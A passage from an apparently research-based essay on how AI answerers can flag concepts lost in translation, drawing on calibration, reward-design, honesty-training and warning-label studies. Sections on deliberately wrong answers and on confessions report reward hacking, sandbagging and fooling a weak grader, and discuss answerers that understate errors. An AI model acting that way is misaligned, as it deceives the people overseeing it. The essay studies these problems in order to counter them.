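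(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is 0 if y is inside the interval. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the penalty. An interval of width 10 that contains the truth gets a penalty of 10, while one of width 2 that misses by 1 gets 2 + 20 = 22. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, calls making intervals too wide cowardice and making them too narrow recklessness.

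The factor of 20 means the answerer gets its lowest expected penalty by reporting its honest 90 per cent interval. Raising the upper end by a tiny amount always adds that amount to the penalty, but subtracts 20 times as much whenever the true value is higher still. The answerer should therefore keep raising the upper end until the chance of a higher value is 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling on each side of the interval and a 90 per cent chance of falling inside it.

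For the probe's energy, the asker needs only an upper limit on the error. If that limit should hold 95 per cent of the time, the penalty for errors above it can use the same factor of 20. The real shortfall at 0.1c is 0.75 per cent, so the answerer's total penalty would be 1 for claiming "at most 1 per cent" and 10 for claiming "at most 10 per cent". For claiming "at most 0.5 per cent", it would be 0.5 + 20 × 0.25 = 5.5, because the shortfall exceeds that limit by 0.25 percentage points.

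A large quantity can dominate an average of such scores. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by applying the score to logarithms, so an error of a factor of two gets the same penalty whether the quantity is a hundred joules or a trillion.

### The intervals models give now

Language models usually make their intervals too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each correct answer is a power of ten, about 10¹³ for the pennies. When several models were asked for 99 per cent intervals, their intervals contained the correct answer only 65 per cent of the time on average.

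Asking GPT-4o mini for more confidence made little difference to how often its intervals contained the truth. They did so 63 per cent of the time when it was asked for 90 per cent confidence and 64 per cent when it was asked for 99.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*. They took questions with known answers and measured how far outside its interval each answer fell. They then widened every new interval at both ends by one of the largest of these distances. With 500 questions and a target of 99 per cent, it would be the fifth largest. The corrected intervals contained the true answer 99 per cent of the time, and the Winkler score at that level fell by 54 to 62 per cent, depending on the model.

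These models were small and are now old, but newer ones have the same fault. Qin and Andriushchenko gave eleven models 1,000 forecasting questions and asked for 90 per cent intervals. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the true answer 79.1 per cent of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked for 95 per cent intervals on population statistics, such as how common a disease is, and found that only 9 to 44 per cent contained the true value. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently improve coverage, but conformal prediction brought it close to 95 per cent in most cases.

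None of these questions involved a mismatch between concepts. The correction also requires known answers to similar questions, so an answerer that gave good bounds on everyday cases could still give bad ones where a concept no longer fits.

### Getting answers wrong on purpose

Scores can also serve as rewards in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was correct. With a equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

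a − (q − a)²

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. On the kind of question used in training, accuracy was about the same, at 62.1 per cent with the new reward and 63.0 per cent with the ordinary one. The average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. The original model's gap on those sets was 0.40, so ordinary training had widened it. But 0.21 is still a large gap, and the model trained with the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

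The first term, a, is essential. An answerer graded only on its confidence can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different weights on the Brier term. These are its percentages of correct answers on questions where some of the source material might be missing:

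| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, equal weights | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier, double weight on Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If correctness and the Brier term have equal weight, an honest answerer whose chance of being right is p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so trying harder always increases the expected reward. If the Brier term has double weight, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets more reward on average by giving up on hard questions. In some runs it did so openly, answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Double weight did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to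 nearly zero on another.

If accurate flags are rewarded more than good translations, an answerer can translate badly on purpose and then flag the answer with complete confidence. The reward for a good translation therefore has to be large enough that spoiling one never increases the answerer's total reward.

### Charging for hedges

Another approach is to penalize vague language. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns to write detailed captions for images. A second model, the judge, compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks them against the image. It counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement.

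The researchers also added a penalty for hedging too often. Their software counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", and each caption gets a free allowance that depends on its length. If there are n such phrases and the allowance is m, a caption over its allowance has its reward multiplied by

e^(−k(n − m))

where k sets how severe the penalty is. Without the penalty, captions contained 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words. With it, they contained 0.89. Invented details fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, so the model gave up half its hedges at little cost in accuracy.

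A fixed allowance would suit flags less well, because someone designing interstellar probes may ask fifty questions in a row that all need a flag. An answerer might also learn to hedge in phrases that aren't on the list. Penalizing a flag only when the translation was good would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to know whether it was good.

When the judge gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10, the model learned to write less, inventing fewer details but leaving out more. An answerer could similarly give one reading of "mass" and omit the others. Scoring omissions separately discourages this, but only if the judge can detect them. In the same captions, the judge found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human reference caption, but only 0.44 without one.

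To discourage flags on trivial points, the reward for a flag needs to depend on the stakes. The captioning system gives serious errors a larger weight than minor ones. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 invented details and 0.49 missing facts. When the worst errors counted double, they averaged 1.32 and 0.92, so the weights also made the model more cautious. For flags, the weight could be the largest change in any outcome that the asker has listed as important. A flag about the dust on the probe would then earn almost nothing.

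### A separate report for honesty

An answerer will also hide losses if mentioning them lowers the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that conflict. After answering, the model is instructed to write a *confession*, in which it lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether the answer achieved it, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

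OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

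A model might learn to fool the confession judge too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is usually harder than telling the truth. In its example, an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance, so the trick earns more. But if a lie in the confession also fools the judge only half the time, an honest confession earns more whenever the judge can verify it more than half the time. Verifying it should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

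An experiment with a weak grader supports this. The model had to write text in which every sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

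Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, compared this work with two other studies that trained models to report on themselves, one of them by Marks's own group. In the group's study, training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent in five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models trained to lie. Marks concluded that such training helps only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. In the other study, training on honest reports had almost no effect when the model hadn't also learned to lie in the preceding answers.

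Marks is less convinced that a separate channel for honesty adds anything. His group tried several ways to set one up, and none did better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking it for an honest answer. In OpenAI's results, the model already confessed quite well before the training, and its errors showed no deliberate omissions before or after. Marks therefore suspects that the training made confessions more thorough rather than more honest.

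Members of the OpenAI team agree that this may be so, but they don't rule out a gain in honesty, and they point to the weak-grader experiment. Running the same experiment without any reward for confessing would help settle the matter, but they haven't done this.

Confessions seem a good model for flags, because an answerer could report what its translation left out without making the answer look worse to its grader. Marks's finding suggests focusing training on questions where the answerer would otherwise omit a needed flag. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, which might be less of a problem for an answerer that understands the subject better than anyone else.

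The judge is a bigger problem, because it can count the words in a sentence that someone points out but can't look for bacteria its makers have never heard of. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they didn't know to ask about.

### When there is no truth to score against

OpenAI's judge scores a model's account without proof of whether the model broke a rule. It rewards accounts supported by evidence, on the assumption that a true account is easier to produce than a convincing false one. The Brier and Winkler scores, however, can't be calculated without the truth. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. But "Is the probe's mass 1 kilogram at 0.6c?" has no correct answer until somebody chooses an interpretation, so there is no value of *a* to put into the formula.

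Asking reviewers to supply the value of *a* would make the calculation possible, but it would change what the answerer learns. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lossy, but the reviewers recognise only 50 of them and mark the other 950 answers as sound. An answerer that identifies all 100 with certainty gets a Brier score of 0.05, because the reviewers count 50 of its flags as false alarms. An answerer that predicts the reviewers perfectly gets 0, the best possible score. The rule is still proper, but it now rewards accurate predictions of the reviewers' judgements, which is how HumanAnswer gets the better score.

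A better solution is to score only claims that can turn out true or false. A statement about the probe's mass qualifies if it states which interpretation it uses. Forecasts also qualify, and they can measure how much a translation loses. Suppose the doctor hears only that Alice is sick and gives her household a 20 per cent chance of falling ill within a week. The answerer, which knows about the bacteria, privately records 85 per cent. A week later, the clinic calculates both Brier scores and subtracts the answerer's from the doctor's to measure the loss.

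The clinic can learn little from one household. If it falls ill, the difference is 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62 in the answerer's favour, and if it stays well, the difference is 0.68 in the doctor's favour. But if 85 per cent is right, the average over many similar households will be about 0.42 in the answerer's favour, which is the square of the gap between 0.85 and 0.20. With two equally good forecasts, the average would be close to zero. The clinic can therefore estimate how much accuracy the translation loses without understanding bacteria, although the estimate also includes the effect of any mistakes the doctor made in reasoning from the word "sick".

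This method measures only losses that lead to different predictions, and only once the outcome is known, so it can't score a flag about machines that will do nothing for thirty years. It also can't settle whether a word applies to a strange case, since everyone may agree on what will happen to the mirrored dog and still disagree about whether to call it healthy.

### Flags nobody can check

A flag that nobody can check is what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages become vaguer as the interests of the sender and the receiver diverge.

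Their standard example applies to flags with little change. Suppose the error in a translated answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 per cent. The asker wants to estimate it as accurately as possible. The answerer wants the asker's estimate to be b percentage points too low, perhaps because people give higher ratings to answers that seem more exact. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the asker's estimate and the estimate that side prefers.

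Exact figures can't survive even a small conflict of interest. If the asker believed them and b were 1, an answerer with an error of 6 per cent would report 5. An asker who understood this would add 1 to every figure, and the answerer would then report 4. Only broad categories are stable:

| Bias b (percentage points) | Most categories the answerer can use | What the flags can convey |
|---|---|---|
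| 0 | No limit | The exact error |
| 0.1 | 7 | One of seven ranges |
| 0.5 | 3 | Below 5.3%, 5.3% to 8.7%, or above 8.7% |
| 1 | 2 | Below 7% or above 7% |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | Nothing |

When b is 1, an asker who hears "below 7 per cent" will estimate 3.5, and one who hears "above 7 per cent" will estimate 8.5. An answerer whose error is exactly 7 would like the asker to believe 6, which is 2.5 away from both estimates, so it is indifferent between the two flags. It prefers the first flag if its error is smaller than 7 and the second if its error is larger. Both flags are therefore true, but the reassuring one covers a range more than twice as wide.

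The theory assumes that the asker knows about the bias and allows for it. A trusting asker would get estimates that are too low.

Giving flags their own reward, as OpenAI does with confessions, can bring b closer to zero. Checking some of the flags also helps, because the answerer then risks a penalty for understating an error. Suppose the answerer gains 1 point by understating an error and loses 20 if caught. If every check exposes an understated error, checking 1 flag in 20 cancels the gain. If a check exposes only half of them, the asker has to check 1 in 10. If the error involves a concept that none of the checks can reach, checking more flags won't change what the answerer gains by understating it.

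## How do people who are not experts read the flags?

An accurate flag is little use if the asker misreads it. Nobody seems to have tested how laypeople read flags on translated concepts. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on warnings, chatbot disclaimers, displays of a model's uncertainty, and weather forecasts. Most of those labels mark something false or doubtful, whereas a flagged answer may be as good as human words allow.

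### What people make of silence

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 news headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the twelve false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, this group rated the accuracy of the tagged headlines at 0.187, while a control group that saw no tags rated false headlines at 0.220. But the first group rated the untagged false headlines at 0.229, slightly higher than the control group did. This rise, the *implied truth effect*, was about a third as large as the drop for tagged headlines.

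Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. Pennycook and colleagues then stamped "FALSE" in red across three quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which ones they would consider sharing. The stamp reduced sharing from 29.8 to 16.1 per cent, but sharing of the unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2 per cent. If both effects stayed that size however many headlines were stamped, stamping fewer than about a third of the false ones would increase overall sharing of false headlines. They probably wouldn't, because people who know that fact-checkers cover few headlines have less reason to trust the unstamped ones.

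This reaction can be rational. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, a reader has a prior belief that a headline is true and some idea of how often fact-checkers examine headlines and make mistakes. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, a missing warning should then make the headline more believable.

The same reasoning applies to flags. Let π be the share of answers that are lossy, s the share of lossy answers that the answerer flags, and f the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. Then

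P(lossy | no flag) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10 per cent of answers are lossy and the answerer never flags an exact one. If it flags 80 per cent of the lossy answers, an unflagged answer has a 2.2 per cent chance of being lossy. If it flags only 20 per cent of them, the chance is 8.2 per cent. An asker who assumes the chance is 2.2 per cent when it is really 8.2 per cent underestimates the risk almost fourfold. An asker who takes every unflagged answer as exact is assuming that the answerer flags every lossy one.

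Some people do seem to make that assumption. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, 21.5 per cent of the people asked about the untagged headlines thought that fact-checkers had verified them. The effect could be stronger for an AI's flags, because people know that fact-checkers can't read everything, but they may reasonably suppose that an AI which flagged its last answer has also considered this one.

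A test with images found a weaker effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, six with images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of those six. Labelling reduced belief that the pictured events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images, and increased it by about a fifth as much for unlabelled ones.

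The absence of a flag could also mislead readers within a single answer. A participant in a study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, said the highlights might make people assume the rest of the text was fine. That is only one person's comment, but readers who see a flag on one sentence of a long reply might well assume the same about the other sentences.

### When the flag is on the wrong answer

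In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people in which they misplaced warnings on headlines. Participants still relied on the warnings when deciding what to trust. Horne and Nevo attribute this to habit, since the warnings people see in daily life mostly come from humans and are mostly right. They conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label all false content. A doctor who has never heard of bacteria is even less able to recognize a mistaken flag than a newspaper reader is to recognize a mistaken warning.

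*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the experiment closest to divergent readings, which uses a puzzle. A person who can see the finished pattern describes a piece, and an AI has to find it among 24 pieces, many so similar that "the pink piece" may fit several. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such conversations and asked whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time.

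| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With only the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped a lot, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide which moves to hedge. When they used the AI's reported uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were right, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87 to 49 per cent. On these puzzles, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

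The results for wrong moves without a hedge are mixed. People who saw the AI's own hedges accepted 62 per cent of these moves, against 56 per cent for people who saw only descriptions. With the well-placed hedges, acceptance fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Poelitz and colleagues offer these figures only as description, but the fall suggests that good hedges can make people more cautious in general.

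The plain description accounted for about half of the effect, and this part should carry over well to flags that state how the AI interpreted a term. People could compare "a blue spiral" with the pattern in front of them, and a Newtonian who reads "I took mass to mean momentum divided by speed" can check that against the calculation at hand. It won't carry over to a flag about bacteria, because the doctor has nothing to compare the description with.

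### More detail, less checking

Marking the exact words where a translation is weak seems natural. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tried something similar with 192 people, who used a language model's answers to decide eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the argument, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red.

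The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0 per cent of the time compared with 67.4 per cent for the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong, so people were no more selective about which answers they trusted. The scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. People followed a link on 31.8 per cent of questions, compared with 55.7 per cent, and searched the web on 24.7 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

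None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately did not correct the scores for the model's overconfidence. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in the results. For flags, the drop in checking is more worrying than the lack of improvement in accuracy, because a flag that lists individual weak steps could look so thorough that the asker stops looking for any it missed.

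A written explanation of the AI's uncertainty had a similar effect. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two documents of evidence. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of what had made the AI more or less certain.

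| Explanation | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 32.1% | 55% |

Explaining the uncertainty made no significant difference to readers' use of wrong verdicts. Some readers found the explanations confusing. For one claim about windmills, the explanation cited the same headline as a reason for more certainty and, two lines later, for less. Still, nearly everyone opened some evidence, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, most people didn't click. An asker is probably more likely to check a flag if they can do it on the same screen.

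General warnings have even less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked about a real quarrel in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner with the words "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" reduced moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. But it didn't significantly change whether people meant to make amends or how right they thought they were, though the data don't rule out a small effect on the latter, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

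Flattery works on people's view of themselves, so readers may find it harder to discount than a rough figure for energy. Even so, experimenters testing flags should probably measure people's decisions, because people who report trusting an answer less after reading a flag may still use the answer in the same way. Changing where a general disclaimer appears on the page may not help. Todkar (2026) tested 52 people in *The Transparency Trap* and found no significant effect of placement.

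### Thirty per cent of what?

Readers can also notice and believe a flag but misunderstand what it refers to, as many people do with weather forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days when conditions are like today's. About two thirds of people in New York chose this meaning, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, and others thought it would rain in 30 per cent of the region. A few people thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain.

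These people understood percentages but mistook the *reference class*, the set of things that the percentage is a share of. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked whether the public misunderstands the probability or the event, and their survey of 79 people in Oregon pointed to the event. Gigerenzer and colleagues also give a medical example. A psychiatrist told patients that they had a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem from Prozac, meaning that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their own sexual encounters.

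Part of the confusion about rain forecasts may come from how researchers ask. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) reports that people found the usual wording of the correct option, "30% of the days like tomorrow", hard to understand or imagine. With an easier wording, about 30 per cent of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", 67 per cent of those who chose one of the listed meanings got it right, compared with 53 per cent in an earlier study. The higher figure may overstate public understanding, because in a pilot test 29 per cent of people took the new wording to refer to forecasters. But on a separate question, 73 per cent recognised that it might not rain at all.

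People can misread flags in the same way. "Accurate to 1 per cent" could mean that the figure is off by up to 1 per cent for every probe, that it has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, or that it is wrong for one probe in a hundred. Suppose the designer of the barrier takes it to mean a 1 per cent chance of error, accepts the risk, and builds the barrier to absorb exactly ½mv². Every probe breaks through, because the formula always underestimates the energy. A designer who reads the flag correctly makes the barrier 2 per cent stronger, and it holds.

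"Approximate" may likewise sound like "unsure". A doctor who reads it that way might order another test for Alice, although no test result will make "sick" a better word for her condition. A limit on where a concept applies can also sound like a low probability that the answer is right. A doctor who takes the earlier warning about recent travellers to mean "probably wrong" will distrust "sick" for all 135 of them, although it describes 95 of them well enough.

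Misreading a number doesn't always change what people do. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain must be before people take an umbrella, the average answers were 56 per cent for those who understood the forecast, 54 for those who took the percentage to mean a share of the time, and 51 for those who took it to mean a share of the region. This may not hold for building a barrier, which, unlike taking an umbrella, can't be undone when the probe misses.

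Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that states the reference class. *Not as gloomy as we thought* notes that attempts to explain forecasts better have helped only slightly, if at all, so a designer of flags should test the wording on real readers. One question would expose the mistake about the barrier: "If 100 identical probes hit a barrier built to exactly this figure, how many would break it?" Someone who understands the flag will answer 100, and someone who has taken it for a probability will answer 1. A clearer flag might read:

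> This figure is too low by less than 1 per cent for every probe at this speed. I am sure about the speed, so measuring it again won't help. I recommend building the barrier at least 2 per cent stronger.

### When is a flag worth reading?

Every flag takes up some of the reader's attention, so an answerer should leave out those that aren't worth it. A simple rule is to flag a loss when

p × C > a

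Here p is the chance that the loss changes the asker's decision from a right one to a wrong one, C is the cost of the wrong decision, and a is the cost of the attention the flag uses up. These are invented figures, with a at £2:

| What the answer leaves out | p | C | p × C | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² is slightly too low for the barrier | 1 in 20 | £10 million | £500,000 | Yes |
| Alice's bacteria will infect her household | 1 in 2 | £400 | £200 | Yes |
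| The same, but the household is already isolating | 1 in 1,000 | £400 | 40p | No |
| Dust adds to the probe's mass | 1 in 100 million | £10 million | 10p | No |

The loss about Alice is the same in both rows, but the doctor needs to hear about it in only one of them.

Minor flags take time to read, and they can also make people skip important ones. Suppose a doctor receives one important flag a day, worth £200 when acted on, and acts on it 90 per cent of the time. If ten minor flags a day reduce that to 80 per cent, they cost £20 a day in total, or £2 each. An AI that deliberately flags everything therefore makes its useful flags less valuable.

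In the puzzle experiment, flags put people off good answers, which the rule assumes never happens. The AI's own hedges reduced acceptance of the hedged wrong moves by about 16 percentage points and of the hedged right ones by 37. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, such a hedge does more good than harm only when the move is more than 70 per cent likely to be wrong. In the experiment, 69 per cent of the hedged moves were wrong, so the hedges did about as much harm as good. If accepting a wrong move were ten times as bad as refusing a right one, a 19 per cent chance of being wrong would be enough. These percentages come from small groups, and the 16-point fall wasn't statistically significant, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for setting a threshold. Telling people what an answer is still good for should put fewer of them off good answers than just saying "I'm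 not sure".

### Who sets the values?

Neither the asker nor the answerer has all the figures this rule needs. The answerer knows what the translation lost but may not know what the asker is about to do. The asker does know that, but can't judge how bad an outbreak would be when its cause is something they have never heard of. They can divide the work if the asker rates numerically how bad each outcome would be, such as a household falling ill, and the answerer estimates how likely each loss is to lead to it.

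The asker shouldn't always have the final say on C, because the choice may harm other people. If the doctor is in a hurry and turns off all but the most serious flags, Alice's family could fall ill. A hospital or a regulator could set a minimum C for such outcomes that individual users can't lower.

The weight given to readers' attention is easier to abuse. A company that sells the AI may set it high, so that few flags appear, because flags make the product look less capable. Or it may set the weight close to zero and flag everything, because the warnings may protect it in court. Outsiders could estimate the right weight by adding minor flags to test cases and counting how often people then miss an important one.

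If the answerer applies the rule to one answer at a time, it can also miss losses that add up. A 40p loss isn't worth flagging for Alice, but it comes to £4,000 if a clinic relies on the same word 10,000 times. The answerer should tell the clinic about the word once, separately from any answer.

### Would it help to mark the checked answers?

Under any such rule, an answer without a flag may still be approximate, and readers may take it as exact. Pennycook and colleagues tested a remedy in their second experiment. A third group saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones, which made it clear that nobody had checked the rest. The implied truth effect reversed slightly, so that this group was less willing to share unmarked headlines than the control group was.

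A similar mark on answers that passed a check could help askers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lossy, and the answerer has time to check 600 chosen at random. It finds 48 of the 60 lossy answers among them and raises no false alarms. If it flags only those 48, the asker can't tell the other 952 apart, and 5.5 per cent of them are lossy. If it also marks the 552 answers that passed, the asker can see that they are safer, because only 2.2 per cent of them are lossy, compared with 10 per cent of the 400 unchecked answers.

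But "exact" would be the wrong word for the mark, since 12 of the 552 answers are lossy. Pennycook and colleagues put "TRUE" only on true headlines, so their experiment doesn't show what people do when the mark is wrong. Horne and Nevo's results suggest that many would believe a wrong mark. And if the check misses every loss that involves a concept people lack, the mark will be most misleading where askers are least able to notice. The mark should therefore name the use the answerer checked, such as "checked for predicting Alice's coming week, not for choosing a drug".
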